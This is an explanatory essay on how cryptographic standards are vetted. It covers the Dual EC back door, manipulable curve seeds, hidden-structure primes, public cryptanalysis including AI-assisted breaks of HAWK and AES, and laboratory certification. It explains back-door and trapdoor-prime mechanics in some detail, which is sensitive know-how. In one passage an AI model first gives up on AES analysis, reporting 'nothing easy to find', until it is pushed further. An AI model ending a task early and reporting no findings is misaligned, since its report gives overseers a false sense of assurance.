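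These times come from a cluster of 16 processors. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 processors would finish most of the attacks within a minute. The attacker can also use old recordings of connections, and recovering a server's state lets the attacker decrypt its later connections to any client. If the server signs with the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an attacker who predicts one number can learn its long-term identity key.

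### The 2007 revision and Extended Random

Dual EC lets software mix extra input, such as the time, into the state at each request. In NIST's first version, from June 2006, the generator hashed this input and combined the hash with the state s to get a new number t, which made the next state x(tP). Someone who knew d could still compute x(sP) from an output, but the generator no longer used that number. Guessing the extra input didn't help, because computing t also required s, which the attacker didn't know. The back door therefore failed against software that supplied extra input and requested at most 30 bytes at a time. It still worked within longer requests, because the generator took some steps without mixing in any input.

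NIST's March 2007 version added a plain update, s′ = x(sP), at the end of every request. Anyone who knows d can compute s′ and then needs to guess only the extra input.

The official reason for the change was "backtracking resistance", meaning that a thief who steals the current state shouldn't be able to work out earlier outputs. The 2006 version had a small gap, because a thief with the state s could recompute the latest output, x(sQ), until the next request. But Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could have closed the gap by mixing in new input straight after each output and then updating the state. That would have been simpler and faster, and it would have kept the obstacle to the back door.

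Extended Random was a proposed addition to TLS. Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA published it as a draft in April 2008, with funding from the US Department of Defense. It let both sides of a connection send longer public random values, of at least 256 bits instead of the usual 224. When a full block of Dual EC output is visible, the holder of d needs about 2¹⁵ steps instead of 2³¹, a saving that matters mainly when attacking millions of connections. For the larger Dual EC curves, whose blocks have 368 or 504 bits, 224 public bits are too few for the attack to work, but a long enough Extended Random value makes it feasible.

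The draft justified the extension by saying that public random values should be twice as long as the security level "for cryptographic parity", a phrase it did not define and cryptographers don't commonly use. Avoiding repeats doesn't explain the need for longer values either, since a server that produced 10¹⁸ random values of 224 bits would have less than one chance in 10³¹ of repeating one. The IETF never standardised the extension. BSAFE offered it as an option, and a 2012 survey of TLS traffic found that about one connection in 77,000 requested it.

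Both changes made the back door easier to use, and the official reasons for them were weak. *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem*, another 2014 page from the Dual EC researchers, does not claim that anyone intended this effect, and the published record doesn't establish whether anyone did. A reviewer can still ask whether a revision to a standard would help someone who knows a secret about the constants, without first proving that such a person exists.

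### Recomputing a constant from its seed

A designer can use a well-known method to choose Q so that nobody learns d. The designer picks a seed, which can be any string of bits, and puts it through a hash function, a public procedure whose result nobody can control. The result becomes the x-coordinate of Q. If the curve has no point with that x-coordinate, the designer tries another seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published seed, which makes Q verifiably random. To find d, the designer would have to solve the same discrete logarithm problem as everybody else.

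Certicom described this method in its January 2005 patent application, with the condition that P must also be verifiably random or have been established beforehand. Otherwise a designer could generate Q honestly and then publish P = dQ. NIST's standard explained how to generate replacement points verifiably at random, but it advised against using them and did not allow products that used them to be validated. Kelsey said in 2013 that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever generated replacement points.

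To check a constant, a reviewer asks for the seed and the exact procedure, recomputes the value with independent software and compares it with the specification. This takes seconds. It takes longer to list every decision the designer could have made differently, including the choice of seed, and multiply together the number of options for each. The product is the number of constants the designer could have looked through before publishing one.

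### The BADA55 curves

*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), by Bernstein, Lange and six colleagues, treats the choice of a curve as a game with three players. Jerry, a central authority, publishes a curve with supporting data such as a seed. Alice and Bob apply whatever test the public considers adequate, and use the curve if it passes. The paper examines how much work Jerry would need to do to find a curve that passes the test but has a weakness only he knows about. Its stated purpose is to assess the difficulty of sabotage, not to record which standards have been sabotaged.

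To show that a published seed does not rule out a deliberately chosen curve, researchers generated curves whose coefficients contain the hexadecimal digits BADA55. Each curve comes with a seed from which anyone can recompute the coefficient. Six chosen digits appear in a given place about once in 16.8 million random values, so the researchers tried seeds until they got the digits they wanted. Someone who secretly knew how to break one curve in a million could search for such a curve in the same way.

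Forbidding arbitrary seeds and requiring a familiar number such as π helps less than it seems to. A designer can still choose among π, e, several square roots, logarithms, sines and cosines, and can then choose a hash function and a way of writing the number in binary. Seventeen constants and seven hash functions give 119 combinations. Four more decisions with ten reasonable options each bring the total to 1.19 million defensible combinations.

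SafeCurves, a website that compares elliptic curves, grades them by how much freedom their designers had. It calls a French government curve, ANSSI FRP256v1, "trivially manipulatable" because it came with no explanation. It rates NIST's P-256, which has a seed, "manipulatable" because nobody could explain the seed at the time of the assessment. It rates the German-led Brainpool curves, which come from digits of π and e, "somewhat rigid", but lists open questions such as why the designers hashed with SHA-1. Bernstein has an interest in these comparisons because he designed Curve25519, a competing curve that does well in them.

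Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who maintains widely used software, thinks this kind of rigidity is overrated. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he writes that no choice is objectively best and that people can argue rationally for many different ones. The BADA55 work supports him, and it also explains why the count is worth doing. A count of a million means that the procedure can't rule out a weakness found in one curve in a million, so confidence on that point has to come from somewhere else. Such a count is not evidence of sabotage.

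### The seeds of the NIST curves

NIST published the curves P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 in 2000. Each came with a seed from the NSA, and anyone could hash the seed to check the curve's coefficient. Nobody outside the agency knew where the seeds had come from. The usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA made them in 1997 by hashing a joke like "Jerry deserves a raise", then forgot the wording. Solinas died in 2023, and that year Valsorda and other donors offered $12,288 for the original phrases, tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

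The story turned out to be wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds in under half an hour, after an employee asked how somebody might have generated them. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random-number generator of the 1990s, and wrote a scanner to compare 34 possible arrangements with the published values. Several seeds had a zero as the top bit of every 32-bit block, which is typical of lrand48, a generator in the C standard library. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock.

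The ten recovered times fall between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256 is candidate number 1,842 from a run that began on 16 August 1997. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the recovered states reproduce all 160 bits of each seed, which is strong evidence. Anthropic published its code, so anyone can rerun the calculation without having to trust Anthropic. Valsorda confirmed the result.

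The details still unexplained include the seed of another curve, B-163, and the base points of four of the five main curves. A base point is the standard starting point for calculations on a curve, and P in Dual EC is one. Reports differ on how the program chose among its candidates. News.at writes that the NSA published the first candidate that gave a valid curve. ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA* and IT之家's *Claude 当起“数字考古学家”* both report that the program passed over some usable candidates for unknown reasons.

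Valsorda's figures from 2023 support the second account. He calculated a 99% chance that a search for P-256 would succeed within 1,175 attempts, so a first success on attempt 1,842 would have been unusual. The program may have applied another test that nobody wrote down.

The discovery greatly reduces the designer's apparent freedom. A 160-bit seed can take about 10⁴⁸ values, but there were only about 30 million seconds between May 1997 and April 1998. A search was still possible. Somebody who ran the program once for each second, and kept one curve from each run, could have expected to find about 30 curves with a one-in-a-million weakness. This would have required very heavy computation for 1997, and nothing suggests that anyone did it. Anthropic considers malicious selection implausible.

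There is a better reason to trust the curves, and it depends little on the seeds. Valsorda cites the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who argue that to plant a weak curve, the NSA would have needed to know of a class of weak curves large enough to find one by searching, and academics and companies would have had to miss that class for 25 years. Valsorda adds that exploiting such a weakness would require no secret key, so a rival government that discovered it could attack American users too. Dual EC's back door has neither drawback, because it works on a sound curve and only the holder of d can use it.

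### Primes with a hidden structure

Older key exchange and signature methods use ordinary arithmetic modulo a large prime p. They also depend on a discrete logarithm problem, and many users can share the same prime. The best general attack, the number field sieve, runs much faster on primes of a special form, for which somebody can write down two polynomials that share a root modulo p and have small enough coefficients. Usually this form is obvious. The number 2¹⁰³⁹ − 1, for example, is 2x⁶ − 1 with x = 2¹⁷³.

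In 1992 Daniel Gordon showed how to hide it. The designer chooses the polynomials first and publishes only the prime that results. Experts at the time mostly thought such a trap would be difficult to conceal, and for the 512-bit primes then under discussion they had good reason. Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, tried it with 1,024 bits. Their prime is

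p = 1155u⁶ + 1090u⁵v + 440u⁴v² + 531u³v³ − 348u²v⁴ − 223uv⁵ − 1385v⁶,

where u and v are secret numbers of 51 digits each. Written out in full, p looks like any other prime of its size.

Building it took the equivalent of 12 hours on one processor core. The main computation then took about two months on academic machines, using up to about 3,000 cores at once. After that, each key took 80 minutes to break. By comparison, experts estimated that attacking an ordinary 1,024-bit prime would need special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

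Someone who suspects a trap could try to guess the small coefficients, but there are slightly more than 2⁸⁰ possible sets, and testing them all would take longer than attacking the system directly. Fried and colleagues therefore conclude that detection seems infeasible, and that users can defend themselves only by demanding verifiably random primes.

Few people checked where the constants came from. NIST's signature standard describes how to generate a prime from a seed, but makes publishing the seed optional. In 2015, 37% of the million most popular websites supported a single 1,024-bit prime that was built into the Apache web server without a published seed. An IETF document, RFC 5114, specifies other primes taken from NIST test data, also without seeds, and more than 900,000 TLS servers used them in September 2016. Researchers found no widely used prime with a concealed weakness, but this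 is only mildly reassuring because, by their own account, they would not have detected a well-hidden one.

### What a published seed rules out

A seed protects very well against rare structures. With coefficients of the size used in 2016, fewer than one 1,024-bit number in 2⁶⁰⁰ has the hidden form, so no designer could find one by trying seeds. A seed also protects against a secret relation between P and Q, because each new seed gives a new point and leaves the designer with a new discrete logarithm to solve. It protects less well against flaws that affect one constant in a million, and not at all where the designer has explained only some of the constants.

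| Constant | Published origin | What the designer could still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Q in Dual EC | None | Any point, including one with a known relation to P |
| ANSSI FRP256v1 | None | Any curve |
| RFC 5114 primes | NIST test data, without seeds | Any suitable prime, including one with a hidden structure |
| NIST P-256 coefficient | A seed, traced in 2026 to a clock time | The time, and perhaps which valid candidate to keep |
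| Brainpool coefficients | Digits of π and e, hashed | The hash function, the constants and the way of combining them |
| Curve25519 coefficient | The smallest positive integer that meets stated requirements | The requirements |

The seed can come from a public event that nobody controls, so that the designer doesn't choose it. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* proposed generating a curve from the results of many national lotteries in February 2016, so that "nobody (even us!) can put a trap in it". The designer has to publish the complete procedure before the draws, including which lotteries count and what happens if one is cancelled, because somebody who settles these details afterwards can again try several versions and keep the one they like.

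NIST's *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023) still recommends the agency's older curves. It also adds two newer Edwards curves for speed, simpler implementation and better resistance to attacks that measure a device's timing or power use. Replacing P-256, one of the older curves, would have been expensive, and nobody had found anything wrong with it.

A design can be bad even if its constants are verifiably random. If NIST had generated Q from a published seed in 2006, that would have prevented the back door, but Dual EC would still have been slow and its output biased. Finding these faults requires analysing the generator itself.

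## Public analysis of a design

In the spring of 2006, academics in Norway (Kristian Gjøsteen) and the Netherlands (Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko) read NIST's draft of Dual EC and found the bias that distinguishes its output from true randomness. This was public review, the analysis of a published specification by people its author did not choose. Nobody has ever proved outright that a practical cipher is secure, so confidence in one depends on who has tried to break it and how far they got.

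### Attacking a weakened version first

Most ciphers scramble a message by repeating one fairly simple step, called a round. Cryptanalysts, who look for ways to break ciphers, usually remove rounds until an attack works and then publish it. Others try to extend the attack by a round or reduce the computation it needs. An attack counts as a result if it takes less work than trying every key, even if it is still impractical to run. The rounds that no attack has reached are the cipher's security margin.

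Each added round can make DES much harder to attack. Biham and Shamir's attack follows a chosen difference between two messages through the cipher. Their best difference returns to its original form after two rounds in about one pair out of 234. An attack on all 16 rounds needs the difference to persist through 13 of them. The first 12 rounds contribute six factors of 234 and the thirteenth adds none, so this happens in about one pair out of 234⁶, or 2⁴⁷. At eight bytes each, 2⁴⁷ messages come to the 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text in Coppersmith's figure. With only eight rounds, the factor applies far fewer times, and Biham and Shamir broke that version in minutes on a personal computer.

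AES-128, the version of AES with 128-bit keys, has ten rounds, and cryptanalysts have attacked seven. One family of attacks computes a large table of intermediate results in advance and then looks up values obtained from real messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improvement to one such attack, found by Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models. One stage of the earlier attack tried 256 possible values and looked up each. The model found a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is right, so the attacker can skip the guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model offset this with several other speedups, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time. It still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and covers only seven of the ten rounds.

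Attacks on a cipher can become far more efficient without breaking any more of its rounds. LEA, an ISO-standard cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports a new one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and recovers keys within hours on a desktop computer. The other 11 rounds are still unbroken, but such a large improvement suggests that the fourteenth may soon be broken, and Anthropic had already begun to examine it.

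Public-key schemes such as ML-KEM usually have no rounds to remove. Their designers instead publish small versions for others to attack, and use the best known attack to estimate the work needed to break the full-size versions. The margin is the gap between that estimate and the work an attacker could do.

### What the designers of DES knew

The DES figures also show how much IBM's private knowledge of the attack strengthened the cipher. The factor of 234 comes from the S-boxes, which the team chose so that no difference would pass through easily. If the S-boxes had let a difference through once in 16 pairs, the attack would have needed about 16⁶ pairs, or 17 million, which an attacker might well have collected. Outsiders who examined the S-boxes in the 1970s correctly noticed that they were not random, but suspected a deliberate weakness. To someone who doesn't know the attack, a table built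 to resist it can look much like one built to contain a secret weakness.

Coppersmith later explained that IBM kept its reasons secret after talking to the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the method. As a result, other designers did not know to protect their ciphers against it. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a cipher meant to be faster than DES. Biham and Shamir used the method to break its eight-round version with a couple of thousand chosen messages.

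The key length, by contrast, weakened DES. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had recently invented public-key cryptography, estimated that a $20 million machine could search all 2⁵⁶ keys in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a key-search machine for under $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. DES therefore resisted an attack that hardly anyone knew but was vulnerable to searching every key, which suited an agency with a large budget for computers. The designers also did not know every attack. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published a different one that needs about 2⁴³ messages, and the S-boxes resist it less well.

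### Five broken designs

Outsiders could at least read the DES specification and argue about it. Two of the five designs below gave them no such chance.

| Design | Specification | Adopted or submitted | Weakness published | Years between | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | Secret | 1998 | 2021 | 23 | Eight European researchers |
| TEA1 | Secret | 1995 | 2023 | 28 | Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm |
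| SIKE | Public | 2017 | 2022 | Nearly 5 | Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru |
| Rainbow | Public | 2017 | 2022 | Just over 4 | Ward Beullens |
| HAWK | Public | 2023 | 2026 | 3 | Two Anthropic researchers, using Mythos |

GEA-1 encrypted data on early mobile phones. Its 64-bit key sets the starting positions of three shift registers, small circuits whose outputs the cipher combines. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them, but the key can set them to only 2⁴⁰ joint starting positions. An attacker can tabulate the third register and search the other two, so the effective key length is 40 bits. Christof Beierle and his colleagues tried a million random designs of the same type and found none nearly as weak. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which had produced the cipher, confirmed that export rules had limited its strength.

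TEA1 is one of the ciphers in TETRA, a radio system for emergency services and industry. It takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits, so an attacker has to try only about 4.3 billion values, which takes minutes on consumer hardware. Midnight Blue found the weakness by extracting the secret algorithm from a radio.

In SIKE, two computers each compute a secret path from one elliptic curve to another. Each also publishes where certain points ended up, which the other needs to finish the calculation. Castryck and Decru used those points and a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 to check guesses about the path one piece at a time. They recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

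A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations that the owner can solve using a hidden two-layer structure. Beullens showed that an attacker can use the second layer to find one of the secret vectors by solving a much smaller set of equations. Recovering a key for the smallest version took an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

The secret ciphers lasted far longer, but this is weak evidence of their strength, since outsiders had no specification to attack. Beierle and his colleagues received GEA-1 from an anonymous source. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the designers of both secret ciphers had weakened them to meet export rules. Neither weakness is strictly a back door, since anyone who learns the design can exploit it. Only the secrecy of the designs protected users, who relied on these ciphers for decades. By contrast, reviewers removed SIKE, Rainbow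 and HAWK before NIST made any of them a standard.

The table leaves out designs that have survived, so we can't use it to estimate how often public review fails. SIKE shows that several years of review by competent people can miss a complete break that depends on published mathematics. The theorem was 20 years old when SIKE entered the competition, and few of SIKE's reviewers would have known it.

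### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message came from the holder of a secret key. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026) announced on 14 May 2026 that HAWK had advanced after 18 months of second-round evaluation. But NIST thought that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed to be better understood, according to a quotation in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on the agency's mailing list.

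The novel assumption concerns lattices, which are grids of points that many different sets of vectors can generate. HAWK's secret key is a matrix B whose columns generate the ordinary grid of whole-number points. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is roughly B with rows and columns exchanged. For example, if the rows of B are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the rows of Q are (5, 3) and (3, 2). Q gives the lengths of B's columns and the angles between them, but not the directions they point in. Anyone who finds any matrix of this kind that gives the same Q can forge signatures. A few guesses are enough to find one in the two-dimensional example, but HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions.

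To keep the keys short, HAWK builds B as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are polynomials in a number ζ, each with n whole-number coefficients. This gives the lattice extra symmetries. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew an unusual kind of symmetry could halve the number of dimensions in the problem, which would halve the scheme's security in bits. They did not know how to find such a symmetry. A team led by Luo had already found a different one in 2024, and HAWK's designers had amended one of their assumptions to allow for it.

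The missing symmetry comes from replacing ζ by −ζ, which reverses the sign of every odd power. Call this operation τ. Applying it twice changes nothing. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, consider the matrix

V = B⁻¹τ(B),

which measures how τ changes the secret key. An attacker doesn't know B, but can write down two conditions that V must meet:

Vτ(V) = B⁻¹τ(B) · τ(B)⁻¹B = I, and QV = B\*B · B⁻¹τ(B) = B\*τ(B).

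Here I is the identity matrix. The first condition says that τ(V) is the inverse of V. Because V is a 2 × 2 matrix with determinant 1, inverting it only requires swapping two entries and changing the sign of the other two, so this condition is a linear equation. The second condition contains the secret B, but it implies another linear equation whose coefficients the attacker can compute from Q. The whole-number solutions of these two equations form a new lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.

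Finding a shortest vector is usually hard, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the dimension. But after rotation and scaling, this lattice is almost an ordinary grid, with spacing 1 in n/2 + 1 directions and √2 in the rest. An existing method by Léo Ducas handles such grids by solving short-vector problems in only n/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512 that is 257 dimensions, whereas the designers had assumed 452. A common rule estimates the number of steps as 2 to the power 0.292 times the dimension, so each problem takes about 2⁷⁵ steps instead of 2¹³². Once the attacker has V, the procedure of van Gent and Pulles turns V into a working key.

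Straznickas and Weis give total costs in gates, which are elementary logical operations:

| Version | Designers' estimate | Attack, upper bound | Attack, likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | About 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | About 2¹⁴⁷ |

Anthropic's statement that the attack halves the key strength fits the last column, which relies on unproven rules about how lattice reduction behaves. The upper bound is enough to disqualify HAWK-512, because NIST's lowest security level is the difficulty of breaking AES-128, which the agency puts at about 2¹⁴³ gates. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt 2¹⁰⁸ operations, which nobody can carry out today.

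They did break HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a target. Their program, running on a 96-core server, recovered the secret keys for two public keys and checked each by signing a message that HAWK's own software accepted. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) gives the expected time as three hours and 42 minutes. The attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a lattice signature scheme that NIST has chosen. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that the attack targets HAWK's particular algebra, not the general problem of comparing two lattices.

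According to Anthropic, finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The person in charge had studied theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on keeping notes and choosing software. Several copies of Mythos worked together, exchanging messages. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and eventually persuaded the first. Straznickas and Weis describe their role as mainly directing, organising and verifying the work. They also thank the HAWK team for helping to credit earlier research, a task they say is harder when an AI model has done much of the work.

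These claims about the process come from a company that sells the model, but anyone can check the attack itself by running the code. HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June. Anthropic published it on 28 July, and *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records that HAWK was withdrawn from NIST's process the next day. Larger keys would have restored the security, but small keys were one of HAWK's main attractions.

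Other researchers were also making progress against HAWK. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that would recover keys in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions about numbers hold. This would be a far more serious break. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a separate claim in the specification, about what happens when an attacker registers a malformed public key. HAWK's reference software barely checks such keys.

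### The November lattice papers

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's matching standard for digital signatures, depend on a different lattice problem, called learning with errors. Someone picks a secret list of numbers s and publishes a table A together with

b = As + e, modulo q,

where e is a list of small random errors. With the secret (3, 5) and q = 17, for example, one equation might read 2x + 7y = 8, although the true answer is 7. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations by school algebra. With them, nobody knows a practical method once the lists are long.

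ML-KEM keeps its keys small by building the table from square blocks, each determined by a single list of 256 numbers. Cryptographers have long wondered whether this structure helps an attacker. According to the main paper of 30 November, it partly does. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the paper's quantum algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time on some structured problems if they grow in a certain way.

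Quasi-polynomial time grows much more slowly than exponential time, but it can be far longer for small inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that an old attack took 2ⁿ steps and a new one took 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁵¹². The two are equal at about n = 1,000, and at n = 65,536 the new attack is much faster, with an exponent of 4,096 instead of 65,536. A theorist would call the new attack a great advance, but someone with a key of size 256 would have no reason to worry about it.

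The outside reviewers, who received the drafts on 16 November, based their verdict on this kind of comparison, and IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* sets out their reasons. With the new algorithm, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, while the best earlier attacks need vastly fewer. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as a number of qubits, a quantum computer's units of storage, but the group was counting operations.) The new algorithm's advantage also grows only with longer blocks, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping the length at 256.

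The other three papers bear mainly on theory. According to MeriTalk, they show how a solution to one lattice problem helps with another, and they refine estimates of existing techniques. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says the three papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices, while the main result lowers its long-term confidence in structured ones. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. It also says it tested whether the method could be extended to threaten deployed systems and found that it could not.

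That last claim covers only what one company tried, so it is weaker than it sounds. The reviewers expect somebody to improve the algorithm soon, and they consider it an open question whether improvements will ever make the standards themselves easier to attack. Their finding that there is no practical attack therefore applies to the method as it stood in November 2026.

Checking such a result is harder than checking the HAWK attack, since nobody has a quantum computer to run it on. Anthropic released a version of the main claims for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. This leaves little room for an error in the mathematics, but Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security consequences people attribute to it. Someone still has to work out how much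 computation the result implies at n = 256. The reviewers had two weeks with the drafts before they published a first assessment.

### What a failed attack is worth

"Nobody has broken it" is evidence that a design is sound, but the amount of evidence varies enormously. Let p be the chance that a design has a serious flaw before anyone reviews it, d the chance that reviewers would find such a flaw, and r the chance that they would then publish it. If the review produces no attack, the chance of a flaw becomes

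p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr).

If p is 20% and reviewers would find nine flaws in ten and always publish them, the chance drops to 2.4%. If they would find only one in ten and always publish, it is still 18%. If they would find nine in ten but publish only half of those, it is 12%. A review by an intelligence agency that never publishes leaves it at 20% for everybody else. Nobody can measure these quantities accurately for a real cipher, but the formula shows that adding reviewers helps only if it raises d, the share of flaws they would find, or r, the share of those they would publish.

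Adding reviewers raises d only if they try different approaches. All the earlier attacks on HAWK's central problem that Straznickas and Weis knew of used the same symmetry, complex conjugation. NIST had noted in its second-round report that existing techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK. Ten more experts trying the same techniques would probably have added little. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, found the result significant because it combined existing methods that researchers had not connected. Similarly, the attack on SIKE used Kani's theorem, an existing result that researchers had not connected to the scheme.

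Cryptanalysts' attention is also scarce. In December 2025, more than a year into the second round, Liu wrote to the mailing list on NIST's behalf to encourage people to attack the candidates (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025). Academics can publish a paper if they break a famous scheme, but they gain very little if they spend a year trying and fail. A design that nobody finds interesting can therefore go unbroken for a long time without anyone having tried very hard to break it.

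The chance that an attack is published depends on what it would be worth in secret. HAWK protected nobody's messages, so a spy agency or criminal had no reason to keep a break secret, and a researcher had good reason to publish it. When a cipher is widely used, whoever finds a break can gain more by hiding it. The absence of published attacks is therefore better evidence of security for an undeployed candidate than for a cipher that protects banks. This is a strong argument for doing as much review as possible before a standards body adopts a design.

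Cheap machine analysis should raise d, especially for components that few experts have examined. A standards body or a large company can afford $100,000, and the HAWK attack did not need a lattice expert to direct it. But a model's failure to find anything is only as informative as the effort behind it. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, Claude gave up and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find". It made progress only after a researcher had told it several times to look for something new. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs and announced that its model had failed to improve on the known attacks, the statement would have been true but would have provided almost no evidence that better attacks did not exist.

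Failed attempts to break a design are more useful if others can see what they involved. Chris Peikert, a lattice specialist at the University of Michigan, has asked AI companies to publish their failed attempts and give academics access to their strongest models, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. A useful record would include the model, the computing time, the methods it tried and where each one failed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models are the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more.

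Machines can also produce claims faster than people can check them. Mythos took about a week to find its AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not cryptographers, so experts might have been quicker. Researchers can largely check an attack by running it from start to finish, as with the one on HAWK-256, but they can't run one that needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages. A backlog of plausible but unchecked attacks would make it harder to say whether anybody has broken a component.

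The number of people who might hold an unpublished attack also grows. In 1974, finding one took a laboratory like IBM's or an agency like the NSA. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) has a single author, who did not need a laboratory and says that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the main result during a conversation in July 2026. The algorithm solves a problem closely related to learning with errors, but it isn't an attack on that problem's standard form, because it needs more quantum samples than the known conversions supply.

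In the long run, the absence of a published break could become stronger evidence that a component is sound, even though any of these people could be keeping a secret. If five parties independently find the same flaw and each has a one-half chance of publishing it, all five stay silent in only one case in 32. But several of them may use the attack before anyone publishes it. The parties may also not be independent if they all rely on a few similar models, which could overlook the same flaws. A component's years without a published break therefore count for less if most of them came before these tools existed, and the body that approved it has good reason to commission a new analysis whenever much stronger models appear.

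## Laboratory testing of implementations

Public review examines a design on paper. A laboratory tests the product a manufacturer has built from that design, mostly to check that it conforms to the specification. The laboratory does not judge whether the specification itself is safe, and it can miss obvious faults in a product that does not conform.

### What the laboratory does

FIPS 140 testing begins with the algorithms. In a known-answer test, NIST's system supplies inputs to the vendor's implementation and compares its outputs with the correct ones. In one published AES example, the key is the sixteen bytes 00 to 0f in order, the message is 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff, and the encrypted result must begin with 69c4e0d8.

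The laboratory then examines the module around the algorithms. It reads the vendor's documents and checks that the module tests itself as the standard requires. At power-up, the module must run known-answer tests with every input fixed, and it must not operate if a result is wrong. Under FIPS 140-2, a random-number generator also needed a continuous test, which compared each block of output with the previous one and raised an error if they matched.

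Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products, from smart cards to operating systems. The vendor writes a Security Target, which lists the security functions it claims and marks which parts of the product the laboratory will examine. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the work from the experience of testing network and server products at an American laboratory. The evaluator follows the vendor's setup guide to reach one exact configuration and then checks each claim. If the Security Target lists twelve combinations of ciphers, the evaluator offers them one at a time and may find that the product accepts only nine. The evaluator also checks whether the product rejects deliberately broken certificates.

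A correct rejection is harder to document than a success. If a device refuses a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows that the connection closed but not why. The evidence then depends partly on the evaluator's notes. A national authority reviews the laboratory's technical report and issues the certificate but does not publish the report.

Evaluators also try to break into the product, up to a level of effort fixed beforehand. Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN 1 to AVA_VAN 5. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge it needs, and a product fails if they find an attack that is too easy for the product's level. They can still miss an easy attack. Patel mentions a certified PIN terminal that somebody defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto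 an internal wire.

The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration. Evaluations commonly take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so vendors have a strong reason not to change the product afterwards.

### The rule that kept Dual EC's points in place

Generating a new Q from a seed would have removed Dual EC's back door, but NIST did not validate products that used replacement points. Its standard, SP 800-90, recommended the official points "to avoid using potentially weak points". Most vendors used them because of a clause, quoted in *The basic back door*, which said that one of the approved curves, with its associated points, "shall be used in applications requiring certification under FIPS 140-2".

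Bernstein and colleagues traced the rule to the ANSI draft of June 2004. When the editors later added the instructions for generating other points, they left the rule unchanged. This could have been an oversight, but the rule contradicted the NSA's assurance, which Richard George repeated in 2014, that other users could generate their own points. Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the NSA on why the rule forbade this.

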